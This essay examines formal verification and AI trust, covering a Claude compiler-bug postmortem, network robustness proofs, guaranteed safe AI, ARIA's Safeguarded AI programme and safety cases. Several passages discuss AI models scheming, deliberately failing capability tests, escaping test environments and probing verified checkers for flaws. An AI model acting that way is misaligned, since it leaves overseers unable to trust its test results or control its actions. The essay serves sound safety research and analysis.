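In August 2025 users began to complain that Anthropic's language model Claude was giving worse answers. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three separate faults. One sent requests to the wrong servers. Another, a wrong setting, sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third involved XLA, the compiler that translates the model's program for Google's AI chips (TPUs).

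The events behind the third fault began in December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its program sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature 0. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but XLA converted some operations to 32 bits because the chip runs them faster that way. As a result, steps that should have agreed on the most likely token used slightly different numbers.

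In a simplified example, the most likely token has a probability of 0.401, which the 16-bit format stores as about 0.4004. One step finds the highest probability at 32 bits and gets 0.401. If the next step keeps only tokens whose stored probability is at least 0.401, it discards the most likely token.

Anthropic first added a workaround. In late August 2025 it corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed a second problem. To save time, the program used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, which was supposed to make mistakes only among unlikely tokens. But because of a bug in XLA, the method sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools.

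The two problems differ in the same way as undefined behaviour and miscompilation in C. XLA's settings allowed the extra precision by default, so the compiler was doing what its documentation permits. The wrong results from the approximate method, however, were a compiler bug. Anthropic replaced the method with an exact one and now does more of the calculation at 32 bits.

Anthropic confirmed that the compiler bug had affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it had affected two other models. It didn't say how many answers the bug had made worse. The company's tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token. Ordinary software usually crashes or gives a plainly wrong result after an error like this, but a language model may write a slightly worse answer, which is hard to distinguish from its normal mistakes.

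### Compilers that change a model's predictions

XLA is one of several compilers that turn AI models into fast code for particular chips. They merge and reorder calculations, as ordinary compilers do, but with floating-point numbers this nearly always changes the results slightly. In an example from Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, a compiler simplifies

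((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1 to 0.1x + 0.2

The two are equal in algebra. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 0.3 − 0.1 is 0.19999999999999998.

Chen and colleagues compiled three image classifiers with three compilers, on two kinds of hardware. Compilation always changed the classifiers' outputs, by less than a millionth, but every picture in the samples kept the same label. The researchers then searched for inputs where compilation does change the label, and found some for 31 of 100 popular models. An attacker could exploit such differences.

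These inputs are rare because the label can change only if the two highest scores are close. If compilation changes each score by at most d, the highest can fall by d and the second highest can rise by d, so the gap between them must be at most 2d. With a proven value for d, a program could check this gap for every answer and report those where the label might have changed. Language models have more chances of a near-tie than image classifiers because they choose a token hundreds of times per answer.

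*ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often the original and compiled models disagree after small random changes to a given input. As with failure rates, ruling out a disagreement rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 tests without a disagreement. The paper's method stops testing as soon as it has enough evidence, and corrects for checking the evidence repeatedly. Of 840 checks with a limit of one in 1,000, 817 passed, 4 failed and 19 were inconclusive. These results are reassuring about random changes, but they don't rule out disagreements that somebody could find by searching for them.

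These compilers also have ordinary bugs. *Bootstrapping Fuzzers for Compilers of Low-Resource Language Dialects Using Language Models* (Vaidya, Böhme and D'Antoni, 2025) presents Germinator, a fuzzer for compilers built with MLIR, a toolkit that many AI compilers use. Germinator extracts grammar rules from the compiler's own definitions, a language model writes an initial set of test programs that follow those rules, and the fuzzer then changes the programs at random. It found 88 new bugs in six projects, and developers had confirmed 40 and fixed 14 when the paper appeared. Some of the projects are unrelated to AI, and the bugs were mostly crashes and errors in handling types, which are easier to notice than silently wrong results.

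Proving a theorem like CompCert's for an AI model would first require a source program that fixes the order of every addition. The compiler could then make only changes that leave every result exactly the same, which would rule out many of its usual optimizations. The rewritten GPU operations show that this can slow the model down. Even then, the guarantee would depend on the chips, some of which miscalculate without reporting an error.

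### Bounds on a network's output

People can also prove some things about the weights themselves. Most of these proofs concern robustness, which means that a small change to the input can't change the network's answer. Here is a tiny network that looks at the brightness of two pixels, x and y, and answers "yes" if the score is positive:

```
h1 = max(0, x - y)
h2 = max(0, x + y - 1)
score = 2*h1 - h2
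```

For x = 0.6 and y = 0.3 the score is 0.6, so the answer is "yes". Suppose each pixel can change by up to 0.1. We can follow the possible ranges through the network:

```
x is between 0.5 and 0.7,  y is between 0.2 and 0.4
x - y is at least 0.1,     so h1 is at least 0.1
x + y - 1 is at most 0.1,  so h2 is at most 0.1
score is at least 2*0.1 - 0.1 = 0.1
```

The answer is therefore "yes" for every permitted change. But if the pixels can change by up to 0.12, h1 is at least 0.06 and h2 is at most 0.14, so this method shows only that the score is at least −0.02. This is a false alarm, like the one from the simple static analyser that discarded the fact that a ≤ b in the averaging function. h1 reaches 0.06 only at the smallest x and h2 reaches 0.14 only at the largest x, so they can't reach these limits together.

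Splitting the problem into two cases gets rid of the false alarm:

1. If x + y ≤ 1, then h2 is 0, and the score is at least 2 × 0.06 = 0.12.
2. If x + y > 1, the score is 2(x − y) − (x + y − 1) = x − 3y + 1, which is at least 0.48 − 1.26 + 1 = 0.22.

The score is positive in both cases, so the answer is still "yes". A network can need a split for every `max` that could go either way, and 100 such splits give up to 2¹⁰⁰ cases. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the general problem is NP-complete for networks of this kind. Good tools track how the values depend on each other, so they need fewer splits.

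### How large a network the proofs can reach

Katz and colleagues tested their method on networks for a system that helps drones avoid collisions. Each network had 300 units like h1 and h2, and some proofs took hours or days. Since then, an annual competition for such tools has driven rapid progress. The program α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025. The competition's largest networks include VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, although in some of the questions about it, only a few pixels can change. The model in the Feynman test has about 1,700 times as many weights as VGG-16.

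Besides size, another limit is that training a network to be easier to verify makes it less accurate. Ordinary networks correctly classify over 95% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. By 2024, the best networks trained for proofs against changes of up to 8 brightness steps out of 255 classified just over half correctly, and the proofs covered about 35% of the pictures.

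Another method, randomised smoothing, works for large networks because it treats them as black boxes. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the network on each and takes the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of noisy copies gets that label, with p above one half, then no change to the picture shorter than

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the limit is about 1.16. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues used this to guarantee correct labels for 49% of test pictures from ImageNet, a large photo collection, for changes up to length 0.5. Spread evenly over such a picture, a change of that length alters each value by about a third of one brightness step. The guarantee has a small chance of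 being wrong, since it estimates p from samples, and it applies to the vote and not to the original network.

Floating-point arithmetic also causes problems here. Many tools prove properties of a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but the network rounds its results when it runs. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that they could change inputs in ways that fooled a network, even though a tool had verified it as robust to those changes.

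For tasks with a full specification, researchers have proved more than robustness. Jason Gross and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to find the largest of a few numbers, and proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy. The proofs could be much shorter when the researchers understood how the network worked inside. That understanding is hard to get even for these small models, and much harder for a model that writes essays.

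### Why learned components resist specification

A robustness proof compares a network's output for one input with its output for a similar input. If the network mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post, the proof may show that it will make the same mistake in slightly different light. Proving that the label is right would require a formal definition of a pedestrian.

The computer scientists Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry illustrate this with an emergency braking system in which a neural network recognises objects in camera pictures. They consider it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to formally define every kind of road user, whether or not the program that recognises them uses machine learning. Developers use labelled pictures instead, but these cover only a tiny part of the possible inputs.

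The proof also needs a model of the road. If the model allows other drivers to do anything, an accident is always possible and the proof fails. If it restricts them to likely behaviour, the developers have to know how likely each behaviour is, and they may not even know all the factors that matter. Smith's argument about models applies here too, but the problem is harder because developers often use machine learning exactly where they can't describe the surroundings themselves.

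Seshia and colleagues suggest writing the specification for the whole car instead of the network. "Keep a minimum distance from every object" is easy to state, and engineers can use it to work out which of the network's mistakes would matter. Confusing a van with a lorry may be harmless, but failing to detect either could bring the car too close to it. They also suggest having the car monitor the proof's assumptions while it drives, so that it can react if one fails.

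### How far this is from "does not deceive"

Deception can't be measured the way the distance between two cars can. To write "does not deceive" as a postcondition, somebody would have to define what a sentence claims, when that claim is true and what the reader will believe after reading it. To distinguish a lie from an honest mistake, they would also have to define what it means for the model to treat the claim as false, in terms of internal numbers that nobody can fully interpret. A check for false sentences wouldn't be enough, because an obvious joke can be false without deceiving anyone, and an answer can mislead by leaving something out even if every sentence is true.

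Robustness doesn't carry over well to text either. A slightly darker photo of a dog still shows a dog, but adding "not" to "this drug is safe for children" should change a model's answer. In 2020 Zhouxing Shi and colleagues verified the robustness of transformers that judge whether a review is positive. These transformers had up to three layers, and the verification covered small changes to the numbers that represent one or two words. The model in the Feynman test has 94 layers, and its users can type anything.

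Developers can still prove narrower properties of a filter around the model, like the one Melo and colleagues propose. For example, developers could prove that an AI agent never sends an email without a person's approval, but the email could still deceive that person.

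## Whether trust in AI has to wait for the guarantees

People who say trust in AI has to wait for guarantees may be making either of two independent claims. One is that nobody can reasonably trust an AI system without a proof that it is safe. The other is that such a proof, together with guaranteed code, compilers and processors, would be enough to justify trust.

### The argument that only proof will do

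A proof that an AI agent can't send files outside a company doesn't hold if a bug in the operating system lets the agent change its own permissions. An ordinary program would probably never trigger the bug, but an agent looking for a way to finish its task might find it and use it every time. In 2026, AI agents at more than one company got out of test environments built from ordinary software.

Tegmark and Omohundro turn this into a general argument. Gödel proved that any statement that is true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof. From this they infer that, because computers have a finite number of states, any safety property without a proof can be violated. A sufficiently powerful AGI may find a way to violate it, and will do so if it is malicious.

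For a precisely described finite machine the inference is valid, since somebody could in principle check every state. But the proof it refers to may be one that nobody has found, and a machine can be safe even if its shortest proof is too long to write down. Some flaws are also impossible to exploit in practice. Anyone could forge a digital signature by trying every possible key, but with a typical key this would take far longer than the age of the universe. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut, but people trust signatures because experts have looked for one for decades without finding it. Tegmark and Omohundro's own proposal uses signatures to control machines.

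A weaker version of the argument still holds. We learn little from testing about how a system will fare against someone who is better at finding flaws than the testers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months before releasing it. Users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

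### What the proposals would build

Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to discover useful algorithms and then rewrite them as ordinary code that comes with a proof. Chips would run code only after checking its proof, and other machines would have similar checks. If a terrorist group tried to use AI to design a virus, the design program, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones meant to spread the virus would not run without a proof of safety. Neural networks would help find the algorithms and proofs, but mostly wouldn't run in the finished system, because they are too messy to verify.

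Dalrymple and colleagues, who include both Tegmark and Omohundro, don't insist on replacing neural networks. Their "guaranteed safe AI" has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically what would happen if the AI did something.
- A safety specification defines which of those effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

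For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the car, the road, the weather and other drivers. The specification would contain traffic rules and a ban on collisions. Each part can be weak or strong:

| Part | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Cause-and-effect models that experts have fully checked |
| Specification | Rules in English that another AI interprets | Formal rules whose every part a person has checked |
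| Verifier | A standard set of tests | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a world model may be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each step, a system with a proof covering n steps will behave safely in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

After 1,000 steps, this is only 37% with ε = 0.001, but 99.9% with ε = 0.000001. Engineers can estimate ε for a car's brakes by testing them on many roads. It is much less clear how to estimate it for a model of how people will react to a new kind of AI.

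### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple led it when it began in 2024. ARIA originally planned a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA hoped for numerical safety guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

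The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ARIA cancelled a competition to develop specialised AI for the programme because ordinary frontier models would probably have the necessary abilities soon. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million went from this work to tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

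According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as power grids. Its latest call for proposals, which closed on 1 July 2026, offered to fund teams that verify security-critical components and teams that try to break them. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections such as those between parts of a water system. The programme ends in late 2027.

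The change means the programme's leaders no longer expect companies to hold back powerful AI until a gatekeeper exists. We still don't know whether a gatekeeper can work, because nobody has built one at the scale ARIA had in mind.

### How people trust what they can't predict

Tegmark and Omohundro compare their plan to the approval of new drugs, where a company has to prove to a regulator that its product is safe. But the evidence drug companies provide is statistical and comes from clinical trials. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without fully understanding how it works. They know how often it causes harm and at what dose, and they monitor patients' blood.

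Trust in general doesn't require full prediction. A bank can't predict what a new employee will do, so it checks references, limits how much the employee can pay out alone, and requires a second signature for larger sums. Aviation authorities approve airliners without a proof that the software is correct.

These methods rely on conditions AI may not meet. A track record is useful if the future resembles the past, but developers replace AI models every few months, and people give them new tasks. Requiring a second signature helps if the two signers make different mistakes, but two copies of one model may make the same mistake. Limits on damage give people time to learn from failures, as long as the first serious failure isn't a catastrophe.

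Theory can help where experience is limited. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. They use this history to argue that AI needs more than testing. The same history also shows that engineers can make something very reliable without a formal proof, if they understand it well enough to calculate what it can withstand.

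### Safety cases

Engineers in several industries combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A safety case for an insulin pump might include a proof about the code that calculates doses, years of failure records for the motor, and a physical limit on how much insulin the pump can release at once. The proof is one part of the evidence, and the engineers have to explain why all of it together is enough.

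In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that the developers didn't intend. In outline:

```
claim:  the model can't cause severe harm by scheming

  1. To do so, it would need two abilities: to hide its actions as well
     as the most skilled people can, and to understand its own situation.
     (evidence: published research, analysis of threats)

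  2. It lacks at least one of these abilities.
     (evidence: its results on test tasks)
```

If both steps are true, the claim follows. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined the steps, each working about one day a week for three months. They praised the safety case for its clear structure but found that it left important terms undefined. It didn't specify how much harm counts as severe, or whether the "internal deployment" it covered meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

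The reviewers also doubted step 1, which relies on the idea that people under normal supervision can't cause severe harm. CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 caused losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. In 2012, a faulty software change at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. This is a weaker example because the loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both failures were accidents, and an AI that wanted to cause a similar failure would have to make the change look harmless, but that might take much less skill than step 1 assumes.

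Step 2 depends on tests, and a test's value depends on whether the system behaves normally during it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and fully turned on the pollution controls only during those tests. An AI model could similarly fail a test of dangerous abilities on purpose.

Suppose we think a model is equally likely to have or lack a dangerous ability, and that a model without it fails the test 95% of the time. If a model with the ability fails only 5% of the time, after a failure we can be 95% sure the model lacks it. But if a model with the ability recognises the test and fails deliberately 90% of the time, a failure raises our confidence only from 50% to 51%. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same objection to any approach that relies on tests alone. Developers would need separate evidence, for example from studying the model's internal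 calculations, that it can't recognise the test or isn't hiding anything.

Another difficulty is that AI systems change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that traditional safety cases assume a stable design with known ways of failing, which modern AI systems don't have. The Gemini safety case relies on the model lacking certain abilities, such as understanding its situation. Those abilities also make AI products more useful, so developers who work to improve the model are also working against the safety case. The reviewers recommend that a safety case state which observations would invalidate it.

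The people who write a safety case usually want to release the product, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that developers may look mainly for evidence that supports their case. Outside review helps, but the Gemini reviewers had little contact with the company and didn't see its hazard analysis, if the company had one. A safety case can support trust in a particular model for a particular use and period, but today's safety cases offer much weaker support for trusting a model that might be deceiving its testers.

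### Whether the guarantees would be enough

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson lists five limitations of formal verification and argues that proofs won't give strong protection against the main AI threats any time soon.

**Proofs about software don't guarantee physical outcomes.** Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could rule out certain kinds of internal bugs, but it could not show that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On these figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

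**The threats are too complex to model.** Dickson thinks that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a whole human body. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

**Nobody has the starting data.** Google researchers needed 1.4 petabytes to map about a millionth of a human brain, so mapping a whole brain at the same level of detail would take about a million times as much.

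**AI will help too late.** Dickson expects AI to be good at finding proofs, but not at building the models and specifications that the proofs need. Building those might take a superintelligence, which the proofs were supposed to protect us from.

**A proof may not match the machine.** Even if a DNA synthesis machine comes with a valid proof, its buyer can't easily check that the wiring inside matches the proof. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine it runs on at all.

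Omohundro replied that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, so they don't have to verify existing ones. He also said that physicists know the laws that govern everything in everyday life. This is probably true, but it doesn't make the calculations for a human body feasible. His first point is stronger, and it fits the narrower goal he described in the same discussion, of protecting software, encryption and hardware against attacks by AI.

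Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that since every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, it is better to write them down. They add that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This last point is less convincing, because a safety proof has to cover every plan when an attacker needs only one that works, and causing damage often takes less understanding than preventing it.

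The disagreement about DNA comes partly from two different proposals. A reader of Dickson's post objected that Dalrymple and colleagues only want machines that can't make "certain pathogens". A machine could do this by comparing each order with a list, without simulating a person. But elsewhere in their paper, they want machines to reject any sequence that people could use to make pathogens or toxic substances, and Tegmark and Omohundro want designs to be "provably safe for humans". Dickson's objection applies to these broader goals.

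AI has improved at writing proofs since 2024, as the verification of xv6 shows, but it still often writes poor specifications, which fits Dickson's fourth point. On the fifth point, Ammann lists how to match a proof to the right system as one of the programme's open problems. Possible solutions include tamper-resistant chips and cryptographic proofs of which program ran.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a testing tool that about a million programmers use, raises related objections in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. One is that even small language models are far too large for verification tools. Dalrymple and colleagues can avoid this problem by verifying each output instead of the weights. They compare this to chess, whose rules are much simpler than a program that plays it well.

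Hatfield-Dodds answers that even with a world model, somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. A world model can still be useful if the assumptions left to check are few enough for people to examine, as seL4's are, but a model of society would not be that small.

Another proposal is to use AI only to write verified software, and to run that software instead of the AI. Hatfield-Dodds likes verified software but doubts that it can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance, because they think neural networks are special only in how they learn. In their view, once a network has found a good algorithm, ordinary code could run it. Nobody has done this for a large language model, and Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI may need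 human-level intelligence to turn its own knowledge into code. Hatfield-Dodds also warns that a user can turn an AI tool into an agent with a simple loop that repeatedly asks the tool what to do next and carries out the answer.

### A small checker around an unpredictable model

Developers can avoid many of these problems with a small verified program that controls what the model can do, like the filter that Melo and colleagues propose. Suppose an AI drives a car towards a fixed obstacle. The distance is d, the speed is v, and the brakes can slow the car by at least b metres per second every second. The car needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. Every T seconds the AI chooses an action, which can speed the car up by at most a metres per second every second. This program checks the action first:

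```python
def checked(action, d, v):
    travelled = v*T + a*T*T/2          # furthest the car can go in T seconds
    fastest = v + a*T                  # highest speed it can reach
    if d - travelled >= fastest**2 / (2*b):
        return action                  # whatever the AI chose
    return BRAKE
```

The proof that the car never hits the obstacle is short:

1. The car starts with enough room to stop.
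2. If the check succeeds, the car will still have enough room after T seconds, even if the AI accelerates as hard as it can.
3. If the check fails, the car brakes. Each metre it travels while braking shortens its stopping distance by at least a metre, so it still has enough room.

With v = 20, b = 5, a = 2 and T = 0.1, the car needs 40 metres to stop, and the checker takes over when the obstacle is less than about 42.8 metres away. The proof holds even if the model's outputs are chosen to cause a crash.

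It does depend on the brakes and the distance sensor. If rain reduces b from 5 to 3, the car needs about 67 metres to stop, and the checker will brake too late. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring a system for signs that its world model is wrong. They also want a trustworthy backup controller, because switching off the controller of a moving car is unsafe. Ammann's plan includes such systems, with a proof that covers the main controller, the monitor and the backup together.

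In a more flexible version, the AI has to supply a proof with each action it proposes. People then have to trust only the proof checker, not the AI. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker written in 300 lines of Python.

The guarantees for code, compilers and processors matter most here. An agent may look for flaws in the checker, or for a way around it. So developers need to prove that the checker's machine code is correct and that the operating system sends every action through it. They also need a processor that enforces the separation between the agent and the checker. Existing methods can verify a checker and a small kernel, but not a large AI model.

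How much protection this gives depends on whether somebody can define the harm in terms of things the checker can observe.

| Harm | What a checker can enforce | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a fixed obstacle | A safe stopping distance | A faulty sensor or a slippery road |
| Stealing money | Approved recipients and a daily limit | A fraudulent bill from an approved recipient |
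| Making a dangerous virus | No sequences from a list | A new virus that isn't on the list |
| Breaking into other computers | No contact with unapproved computers | An unknown bug in an approved one |
| Deceiving people | Limits on who receives messages | Almost any deception in a permitted message |

The first few rules are useful because they concern a number, a list or an address. Breaking into computers is harder to define, because a series of normal-looking requests can trigger a bug nobody knows about. To rule this out, a checker would need a model of every computer the agent can contact, or would have to block contact altogether.

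Stricter rules also make the AI less useful. A company could let an agent write code on an isolated machine and allow only verified programs to leave it, and the agent would still be very useful. But a medical chatbot affects people almost entirely through what they read. Developers could prove that it never opens another patient's records, but not that its advice is good.
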